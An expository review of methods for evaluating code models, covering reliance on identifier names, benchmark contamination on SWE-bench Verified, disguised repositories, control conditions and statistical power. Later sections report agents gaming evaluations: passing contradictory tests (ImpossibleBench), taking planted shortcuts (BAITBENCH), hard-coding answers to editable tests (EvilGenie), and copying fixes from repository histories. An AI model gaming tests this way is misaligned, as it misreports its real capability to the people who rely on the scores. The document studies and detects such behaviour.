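Shen and colleagues used a similar control when they studied the names of external functions. They could not simply rename these functions, so they added a line that gave each one a new local name. As a control, they inserted dead code of similar structure without the renaming. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to judge whether programs matched their descriptions, scored 71.5% on the original code, 56.2% with the dead code and 53.7% with the renaming. The names therefore account for only 2.5 points of the 17.8-point loss. (Another table in the study gives the starting score as 67.6%, which would make the total loss 13.9 points.) GPT-4o-mini lost 4.2 points with the renaming, 3.8 of which remained after accounting for the control.

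### Missing names and misleading names

In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues replaced local names with either placeholders or names from an unrelated program. One test presented two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program the names came from.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
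| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did almost equally well with placeholders, so they could recognise the program from its code. With borrowed names, they chose the wrong description for about a quarter of the programs, although the code was the same. This is good evidence that they relied on the names, because the only wrong answer available was the one the names suggested.

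Names matter less when a few nearby lines determine the answer. In another test, three models had to infer a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that made the type clear. Changing only the variable's name changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Replacing every name at once had a much larger effect in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a strictly typed language. The model is given the types of all the functions that a function calls and has to state that function's type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 55.9% when all names were replaced, including those of types such as `Int` and `Bool`.

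The answer still follows from the renamed code, but the drop in accuracy after renaming overstates how much models rely on names as a shortcut. The original functions are well known, so a model may have remembered some of their types, and `T1` is harder to keep track of than `Int`. Extra reasoning recovered some of the loss, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 5.3 points on the original functions and 20.7 points on the renamed ones.

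### When the model writes the code

A model that writes code may use names differently, because names can indicate what the code should do. Shen and colleagues tested this on HumanEval by removing the description and giving the model only the function's first line and the start of its body. They then ran the unit tests on the completed function.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
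|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholders lowered scores by at most 4.3 points, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with them. The start of the body was therefore usually enough, either because it showed what the function does or because it matched a HumanEval solution familiar to the model. Borrowed names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. In one example, the code began by computing an average, but the function had been renamed `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a program that counted even and odd numbers. That program fails the tests, but a programmer with no description of the task might also have concluded that the name was right and the first line was a mistake.

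Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, asked five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, to revise Java methods in response to a reviewer's comment, such as a request to check for a missing value. Nine kinds of meaning-preserving edit to the code lowered the number of correct revisions by up to 45.3%. Reordering or restructuring the logic did more harm than inserting dead code, and edits close to the lines under review did the most harm.

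The scoring probably makes these losses look larger than they are. A revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected text, so a model that fixed the problem and also removed a pointless `try` block would fail. Each model's test set also contained only methods that it had revised correctly before the edit, so random variation between runs could only lower its score. Running the revised methods against tests would address the first problem, and repeating the unedited cases would address the second.

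### Sampling from many variants

A single edited version may be unusually easy or hard, so Mahmud and colleagues drew versions at random from a large set of possible variants. For each version, their software picked three of the 14 edits, then the files to change, then 70% of the places in each file where an edit would fit. Because the software did not search for versions that make models fail, the average result estimates the effect of a typical variant, whereas *ReCode* emphasised the worst case.

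They applied the method to coding agents that repair software issues, with edits spread across the repository. Each agent made 20 attempts at every original issue and one attempt at each of 20 edited versions. Using 20 versions once gives a more precise average than using fewer versions repeatedly. If an experimenter has $R$ runs in total and uses each version $K$ times, the variance of the estimated success rate is

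$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the chance of success differs between versions, and $\nu$ is the average variance between runs on the same version. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and $\nu$ is 0.15, twenty versions with one run each give a standard error of 9.7 percentage points, while four versions with five runs each give 13.2. However, with only one run per version, we cannot tell which versions are harmful.

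The study covered 54 issues and 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The success rate fell in 13 combinations, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three issues accounted for about two-thirds of it. The data provide little evidence about individual issues. Only 14 of 432 single-issue intervals excluded zero, while about 22 exact 95% intervals would do so by chance if the edits had no effect.

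Successful repairs also cost up to 22.9% more. Many of the edits add code, so the agents had more to read, and without a control that used inert insertions, it is unclear how much of the increase came from length.

### When the answer should change

To test whether a model works from the task it is given or reproduces a memorised solution, an experimenter has to make an edit that changes the meaning, because both kinds of model give the same answer before and after a meaning-preserving edit. If `>` becomes `>=` in `count_long`, the result for "tree", "oak" and "willow" rises from 2 to 3, and a model that still outputs 2 has missed the change. In a code-writing task, the equivalent edit would change "longer than the limit" to "at least as long as the limit".

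Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited the descriptions of 50 problems from the programming site LeetCode in three ways. One series of edits deleted words, another flipped important words, for example from "max" to "min", and a third replaced ordinary terms with obscure jargon. The edits in each series accumulated over up to ten steps. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, which were then run against the tests for the original problem. In half of the prompts, the neutral name `solved` replaced the descriptive function name.

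| Edit to the description | Passed original tests, real name | Passed original tests, masked name |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flipped words | 46% | 34% |

Deleting words barely lowered the pass rate as long as the function kept its name. Ismailov and Asanova report deleting 90% of the text, but they also describe removing a tenth of the remaining tokens at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. In either case, the models must have got much of the task from something other than the deleted words.

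The models may have memorised the solutions, since LeetCode problems and their answers are widely available online. They may also have guessed each task from its descriptive name and input types. Repeating the experiment with unpublished problems would help separate these explanations, because a model could still infer the task from the name without having seen the solution.

When the flipped words changed the task, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having adapted, but they acknowledge that the original tests cannot show whether a program solves the new task. Some of the 54% may be wrong, since the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. Some of the 46% may also solve the new task, because a flipped word doesn't always change the results that the tests check.

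A separate test suite for the changed task would resolve this if the two suites require different results. A program that passes only the new tests solves the changed task, one that passes only the old tests still solves the original task, and one that fails both solves neither.

Masking the function name lowered the pass rate after word flips from 46% to 34%. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models rely more on the description when the name is masked. But masking also lowered the pass rate after deletions, so some of these programs may have failed because the model had less information.

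Replacing ordinary words with jargon is a poor test of either kind because the right answer is unclear. One problem asks how many segments a text contains, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When the edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", all the models still split the text at spaces, as most programmers would.

### When is a name legitimate evidence?

Programmers rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading names gave them a false first impression. Lower accuracy with placeholder names is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because replacing the original names may have removed information that programmers also use.

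A model that follows a name instead of the code is taking a shortcut if the code determines the answer. The code does determine the answer when the task is to predict a program's output, since the comment above `count_long` cannot change what the function returns. It is less clear whether following the name is a shortcut in the HumanEval completions, because the function's name was part of the request.

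A comment that contradicts the code is ambiguous in real software too. If the comment above `count_long` describes it as returning the length of the longest word, but the function returns something else, the comment may be out of date or the code may be wrong. An agent asked to repair the function should find out which, for instance by checking how the rest of the program uses the result. An experimenter who wants to count one answer as wrong must state in the prompt whether the code or the comment takes priority.

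A misleading name may also do less harm to an agent that can run code. The models in Lam and colleagues' experiments had to work out the result by reading, whereas an agent could call `count_long` on three words and see that it returns 2. That would correct a false belief about what the function does, but the agent still wouldn't know what the function's author intended.

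## Has a coding agent learned to repair software or remembered the benchmark?

A coding agent's training data may include the files and classes of a well-known library, and even the repair the agent is supposed to write. A high score on old issues from public software could therefore come from skill at repair, familiarity with the code, or both.

### Old issues from public repositories

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem. Its fix must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other already passes and shows whether the fix has broken something else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that three engineers independently reviewed each of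 1,699 SWE-bench problems to select these 500.

Models can memorise repairs from public repositories because training data usually includes recent copies, which already contain the repairs. If developers fixed a bug in 2019 and nobody has rewritten that code since, a 2024 copy in the training data includes the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 78.9% of the benchmark's fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. Release notes and online discussions can also reveal a fix.

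Familiarity with a library can be useful knowledge rather than a shortcut. A team that maintains Django, a Python framework for websites, benefits from a model that knows it. But a benchmark score that reflects this familiarity is weak evidence of how well the model repairs a company's private code, a concern that the research group Epoch AI has also raised. In either case, remembering a particular old fix doesn't help with new bugs.

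### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A partial-input control withholds information that the task should require. If a model still succeeds more often than a sensible baseline, it is probably using something other than the intended method. The classifiers that labelled hypotheses without access to the premises were controls of this kind, and their baseline was guessing the most common label.

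A baseline for software is harder to choose. The repositories in SWE-bench Verified have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never find the faulty one. That baseline is too low, because an issue often names a class or includes an error message that narrows the search. A fairer baseline is the same model's performance on similar issues that it is less likely to have seen.

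*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) made this comparison with ten models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus. Each model received only the issue text and the repository's name, and had to give the path of the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file the developers had changed. The last two columns leave out issues that mention file paths or import statements.

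| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of ten models | o3, no paths in text | Average, no paths in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 70% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63.5% | 63% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 59% | 50.0% | 50% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 55% | 50.4% | 47% | 37.4% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its abstract gives a maximum of 53% outside the benchmark's repositories, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

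Much of the 76% must come from ordinary inference, since the models also named the right file for about half of the less familiar issues. The gap of about 17 points between their accuracy on those issues and on SWE-bench Verified is the suspicious part.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to familiarity with the 12 repositories. Their data don't support this well, because the models did about equally well on newer issues from those repositories and on issues from other projects, such as pandas and PyTorch. The large drop is between older and newer issues from the same repositories, which suggests that the models had seen the older issues or their fixes. The right file may also be harder to identify for the newer issues, and a model could understand an issue but give an outdated path because the developers had moved the file. However, "newer" mostly means written after SWE-bench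 was collected, not after each model was trained, so the models may have seen some of these issues too.

In another test, the models received the issue and the faulty file with the affected functions removed, and had to write those functions. Liang and colleagues measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the developers' fixed version. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on other repositories. On the newer issues, six of the eight models wrote answers that resembled the buggy code more than the fixed code. One would expect this if the models had seen the old code but not its repair.

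Given only the lines before a change, the models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the issues. The test did not include unfamiliar issues for comparison, and a short change may be easy to guess.

An agent's path through a repository is weaker evidence of memorisation. *RepoMirage* (2026) found that GPT-5 inspected only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved. Memorisation may explain this, but more than 80% of the benchmark's issues require changes to only one file.

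### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests as well as memorisation. It had audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails.

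Faulty tests can also reveal that a model has memorised the original fix, because it may then pass where a capable programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

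OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorised details of every task, with up to 15 turns of prompting. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change and its line numbers when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not report how often they reproduced such details or how much the exposure raised their scores.

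OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded histories. Those models could look up the fixes during the test, so they didn't need to remember them from training.

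### Disguising a familiar repository

A model may remember a fix and still be able to work it out. To measure how much a score depends on familiarity, an experimenter has to remove the familiar features and keep the task the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a tool for this called SchrodingerRepo. It applies the idea of renaming a single function to a whole repository, along with three other kinds of change:

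1. Level 1 rewrites the issue. One language model rephrases and reorders the text, another checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. Level 2 renames the repository's own files, modules, classes and functions. The replacements are consistent, so if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in other names. Names that belong to Python or outside libraries stay the same.
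3. Level 3 reorders functions and classes within a file where the order does not affect the program.
4. Level 4 rewrites code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way.

Levels 3 and 4 change only the files or passages involved in the developers' fix. Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on each altered repository and kept it only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. This confirms that the bug is still there, within the limits of what the tests cover.

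Level 2 uses a translator that changes the names in everything the agent reads and restores the original names in its commands, leaving the files on disk unchanged. Reviewers inspected 100 random examples from each level and confirmed that the task and the necessary information were the same.

The models used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run up to 250 commands per issue. For each level, Chen and colleagues averaged the results over three differently altered versions of every repository.

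| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Level 1, issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | – |
| Level 2, names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | – |
| Level 3, order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Level 4, local code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | – |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
| Loss in points, all four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 14.4 |

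Renaming lowered scores the most in all three models tested one level at a time. Rewriting the issue made little difference, so the models were not relying mainly on its exact wording. The separate losses don't add up to the combined loss. DeepSeek's total 11.6 points, but it lost only 6.0 when all four changes were made together, so we can't tell from the table what share of the loss each level caused.

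Gemini attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of prior exposure, while the other models attempted all 500. People had identified these 300 by revealing each issue to the models piece by piece and checking whether the models supplied details not yet in the prompt. Gemini's loss was the largest, as one would expect if familiarity mattered, but comparing one model's losses on issues with strong and weak signs of exposure would be a better test.

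With all four changes, the agents' average number of actions also rose by 62% to 116%. For the two models analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. In one Django issue, the agent searched for a familiar method name, found the right file at once and finished in 37 actions. With the names changed, it took 217 actions to make the same repair.

However, as with single functions, the new names may also be less informative. `LedgerSuite` doesn't suggest a set of database queries as `QuerySet` does, so the losses alone do not show that the models relied on memory.

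### The same changes on newer issues

To separate the effect of familiarity from that of added difficulty, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 issues from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, which the model could not have seen in training. If the changes simply made the repositories harder to work with, the model's pass rate should have fallen on these issues too.

| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | All four changes | Difference |
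|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, pass rate | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| Newer issues, pass rate | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, actions per issue | 11.25 | 19.83 | +76% |
| Newer issues, actions per issue | 15.82 | 17.11 | +8% |

On the older issues, the loss includes the effects of lost familiarity and added difficulty. On the newer ones, it should include only the added difficulty. Subtracting one difference from the other leaves the effect of familiarity:

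$$(35.6 - 46.8) - (17.3 - 17.3) = -11.2$$

This assumes that the changes add equal difficulty to both sets of issues. If they do, the whole 11.2-point loss comes from familiarity with the older issues.

The number of actions also rose much more on the older issues, by 8.6 per issue compared with 1.3 on the newer ones, which fits the same explanation. But the agent also read 22% more input tokens on the newer issues, and memory of old fixes cannot account for that. The new names may have been harder to understand, or the model may have known the repositories without knowing the new issues. Chen and colleagues report larger increases in popular, long-standing repositories, which favours the second explanation.

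Action and token counts are also ambiguous measures. An agent that gives up early may use fewer actions than one that searches carefully and succeeds. Input tokens include the growing history of earlier steps, and the replacement names may be longer than the originals.

### Harder issues and a small sample

GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the older issues but 17.3% of the newer ones, so it had fewer successes to lose there. The changes removed about 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer issues would have been only 4.1 percentage points, or four to five of the 19 issues it solved.

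A sample of 110 issues is too small to exclude a loss of 4.1 points. The paper does not report how many newer issues changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. If five had changed in each direction in a single run, the rough 95% interval would be −5.6 to +5.6 points, which would exclude a loss of 11.2 points but not one of 4.1. The experiment is therefore good evidence against equal losses in percentage points, but much weaker against equal proportional losses. It also covers only one of the four models.

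Translation errors could also have contributed, since a wrongly translated command might waste steps or spoil a repair. The steady pass rate on newer issues suggests that the translator rarely fails overall, but it may do worse on particular repositories. Django, for example, assembles some method names at runtime, and these may be hard to translate. Running the translator with every name mapped to itself would reveal some of these faults. The caption study used a similar control, passing its captions through the same software without replacing any words.

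Chen and colleagues also tested two models on 144 questions about three other repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's answer score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the new names, while DeepSeek's fell by only 0.6 points. The questions did not ask for repairs, so losing access to remembered fixes is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4-mini's drop. The new names may have kept it from using general knowledge of the repositories, or just made the code harder for any reader to understand.

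### Sorting issues by what was in the training data

*BenchChecker* leaves the issues unchanged and sorts them by whether the model was probably trained on the fix. It first tests whether the repository was in the training data. The model receives the start of a passage that recurs in the repository and must supply a rare word that the context does not reveal. If a model guesses such words correctly 10% of the time in unfamiliar repositories, it would get at least seven out of 20 right by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

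The next step checks whether the developers' fix was still in the public code at the model's training cutoff. Wu and colleagues tested the method on bugs from six benchmarks, using three open models whose training data is known. It separated seen from unseen fixes with a score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For commercial models, every benchmark repository appeared to be in the training data. The sorting therefore depended on the history of the public code rather than on signs that a model remembered a particular fix.

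Wu and colleagues compared scores on all issues with scores on the issues whose fixes the models had probably not seen. Their totals also allow a direct comparison between those issues and the rest. The table uses each model's best SWE-bench Verified submission.

| Model | Fix probably seen | Fix probably not seen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 12.9% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.0% | 33.3% | 18.7 |
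| Claude 4 | 80.4% | 70.1% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10.5 |

The two groups differ in difficulty. For Claude 4, 14% of the probably unseen issues were expected to take one to four hours, compared with 5% of the probably seen ones. Giving both groups the benchmark's overall mix of difficulty reduces Claude 4's gap from 10.3 points to 5.0 and GPT-4's from 12.9 points to 9.9.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination matters less for newer models, because excluding issues with probably seen fixes lowers GPT-4's score by 42.5% of its original value and Claude 4's by 8.7%. The adjusted gaps shrink much less, since a similar loss in points is a smaller share of a higher score. They also report that all ten leading submissions lose at least 20% on the one-to-four-hour issues. These figures rest on few issues. Claude 4 solved 14 of all 42, and 6 of the 25 with probably unseen fixes.

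Most of the issues date from before 2023, so a fix usually counts as unseen because developers later removed or rewrote that code. Such code may have been harder to repair, which would exaggerate the effect of contamination. But a model may have seen the fix in an older copy or in release notes, which would hide some of the effect.

The pattern also appears in the 128 Java issues of Multi-SWE-bench. In its best submission, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 of the 70 issues whose fixes it had probably seen and 12 of the 58 whose fixes it probably hadn't. It solved a larger share of the probably seen group among both the easy issues (9 of 12, compared with 7 of 15) and the medium ones (16 of 42, compared with 5 of 23), and solved no hard issues in either group. Differences in labelled difficulty therefore don't explain the gap, although these samples are small.

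A model can fail to repair an issue even if it has seen the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten leading submissions all failed the same 30 issues, whose fixes their models had probably seen. The models failed 16 of these mainly because they changed the wrong part of the code.

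## When does a control condition detect a shortcut, and when does it mislead?

The test of GPT-5.4-mini on newer issues included only 110 of them, so it could rule out a large loss but not a small one. Adequate sample size is one of six conditions that an experiment with a control has to meet.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The control removes the suspected cue and leaves the task intact | The score falls only because the task became harder |
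| The control matches every other feature that affects the result | The difference includes the effects of those features |
| The model received the treatment | A useful treatment looks useless |
| There is room to improve | Good and bad treatments get the same score |
| The sample is large enough | Chance hides a real effect or exaggerates it |
| Running the program decides whether it is correct | Headings or a confident tone earn points |

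### How experiments meet or miss these conditions

A misleading test, like a false comment, can separate a shortcut from added difficulty. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the expected result in a test to contradict the problem description, for example from `f(2) == 4` to `f(2) == 5`. A program that follows the description fails the altered test, so a model that passes must have used the test. Added difficulty would only make passing rarer. As with false comments, the prompt must still state which source takes priority.

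A control should match the other features of the condition it is compared with, in training as well as in prompts. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to state which information had influenced their answers. The control used the same training but paired each example with the statement from another, randomly chosen example. The control models therefore also practised the format, but they could not learn from the content of the statements.

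A model may also never engage with the treatment. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents three data-analysis tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on public data but not on hidden data. Kimi K2.5 appeared to take shortcuts least often, in 20.8% of its runs, compared with 50.0% to 76.1% for the other agents. But 99 of its 178 runs recorded no experiments, and the rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%. Both figures are worth reporting, because the runs with experiments may also differ from the others in other ways.

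A pilot is the easiest way to check whether a model has room to improve. Claude Sonnet failed fewer than 5% of the problems without the Popper skill, so the skill could not have raised its score by five points. Problems that no condition can solve also cannot reveal a difference between conditions. If an experimenter uses a pilot to select problems of medium difficulty, the main experiment needs a fresh run of the plain prompt, because some of the pilot's failures will have been due to chance.

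Running a program is more reliable than judging its text, but its reliability is limited by the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems from LiveCodeBench with test files that the agents could read and edit, and hid up to ten more tests per problem. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspect. On 145 problems, this rule flagged six solutions by Claude Code with Sonnet 4. Two were honest attempts, one contained hard-coded answers, and three used rules of thumb that did not solve the general problem. Three more solutions that used such rules of thumb passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests therefore caught four of the seven improper solutions that passed the visible tests.

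### When the distractor does harm

Suppose an experiment with a 1,000-token document gives these results:

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60% |
| Plain prompt with the real document | 64% |
| Plain prompt with a length-matched distractor | 54% |

The content effect is 10 points, but adding the document gains only 4 over adding nothing. A team deciding whether to add the document needs the second figure. The first measures how much the content matters in a text of this length. Reporting only the 10 points would overstate what users will gain, while reporting only the 4 would hide the possibility that a shorter document might do better.

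The six-point loss with the distractor may come from its length or its content. If any text of this length lowers the score, the advice in the real document makes up for that loss. If this particular distractor lowers the score, for instance because its instructions conflict with the task, the 10-point difference overstates the value of the advice. Testing a second distractor on another subject can help decide between these explanations. If the score with it is 60%, the first distractor's content probably caused the loss.

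A two-by-two design separates content from length more fully. Suppose the document contains 100 tokens of useful advice and 900 tokens of background that no problem requires. The experimenter tests the advice with and without the background, then repeats both tests with 100 tokens of neutral text in place of the advice.

| | Neutral text | Advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 100 tokens | 60% | 66% | +6 |
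| Long, 1,000 tokens | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| Effect of length | −6 | −2 | |

If the effects of length and advice simply added up, the long prompt with advice would score 60%, which is the starting 60% plus 6 points for the advice and minus 6 for the length. It scores 64%, and the extra 4 points are the interaction. In this example, the advice helps more in a long prompt, possibly because it offsets some of the harm from the added text. The short prompt with advice still scores highest of the four, but the original three-arm experiment did not include it.

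An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the random variation of two differences. If the two differences are roughly independent, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many problems as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

### How many problems are enough?

Imagine two prompts that give different results on 20% of the problems, where the better prompt wins on 12.5% and loses on 7.5%. The true difference is 5 points. Experimenters usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For a paired comparison, the number of problems required is approximately

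$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $d$ is the share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $d$ = 0.20 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the comparison needs about 625 problems. HumanEval has 164, which gives about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

A significant result on HumanEval would also exaggerate a true 5-point advantage. With 20% discordance, about 33 problems are discordant, and they have to split at least 23 to 10, a difference of 7.9 points, before McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, showed that this risk was common in research on language models. For WNLI, a language test with 147 items, they estimated that an improvement had to be at least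 5.26 points to be detectable with 80% power. The papers that claimed a new record on it reported an average improvement of 1.72 points.

The share of discordant pairs varies widely between experiments. It was about 10% between Huang's full skill and the office-supply text, 22% between the two retrieval settings that Adkins and Trapaidze tested with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% between the Popper skill and the vanilla prompt. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 310 problems when 10% of pairs are discordant and 940 when 30% are. Researchers can estimate the share with a pilot.

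Some pairs are discordant only by luck, so running each problem several times makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. Two answers per problem reduce the variance of the model's average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Further repetition cannot bring the reduction above two-thirds, because the choice of problems also contributes variance. In a paired comparison, repetition can often remove a larger share, since much of the difference in difficulty between problems cancels out.

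Answers to the same problem are related, so an experimenter with four answers to each of 164 problems should compare the average for each problem rather than treat the answers as 656 independent results. Related problems need similar care. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for the grouping. Issues from the same software repository may be related in the same way.

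Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated sampling. It rounds the chance of success on each question to 0 or 1, which triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove in Miller's true-or-false example.

Paired tests also require records that link each problem's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but had not linked them, so its main comparison used the averages of three runs per condition.

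### Showing that two prompts are equivalent

An equivalence test can show whether a non-significant difference means that two prompts perform alike or that the experiment was too small. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The experimenter then usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new prompt is worse by at least the margin and one to rule out that it is better by at least the margin. If both succeed, the prompts are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

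The margin should be justified independently of the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. For a coding prompt, the margin could be the smallest gain that would justify the extra tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, but the effect to be ruled out also began at 5 points. The paper acknowledges that passing the test was therefore compatible with an effect of about that size.

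Showing equivalence can take more data than finding a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the standard planning formula to paired benchmark results. With 20% discordant pairs and no true difference, establishing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power requires about 685 problems, and a 2-point margin requires about 4,300. If one prompt is truly 2 points better, the 5-point margin requires about 1,370 problems, because only 3 points separate the true difference from the margin. HumanEval is too small for any of these tests. Even if two prompts scored the same on it, the 90% interval would be about ±5.7 points.

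Results from two prompts can differ by a statistically significant amount and still count as equivalent if the difference falls within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models' results differed significantly on McNemar's test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point equivalence margin. That margin would be too wide for most comparisons of prompts, where a gain of 4.8 points can be worth having.

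### Why a successful placebo does not prove that content is useless

If a document and its placebo pass an equivalence test, swapping them makes little difference to the average score, but the document's content may still be useful.

A placebo may partly reproduce the treatment, as general programming advice can. A dispute about scientific productivity shows how this can happen unnoticed. A study had found that scientists published more after they began using language models, taking the first abstract that a detector flagged as the start of use. Critics flagged abstracts at random and saw a similar rise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) defended their study in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They replied that scientists who publish more collect more flags of either kind, so the random flags had picked out real adopters 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as chance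 would predict. When random flags were as frequent as the detector's, the rise was still about 13% larger with the detector.

Equal averages can also hide opposite effects, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found with random letters. If repeated runs show that a document reliably helps with some tasks and harms others, it may be worth using for the tasks it helps. Finally, the content may improve something the tests don't measure, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

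### Positive controls and planted shortcuts

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used a positive control, a case with a known effect, to support a claim of equivalence. It compared language models that differ in how they send each token to specialised parts of the network. Five designs of one type were equivalent in prediction error within a margin of 0.03. A design of another type had an error 0.033 lower than the best of them, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The measurement could evidently detect a difference, although this one was barely larger than the margin.

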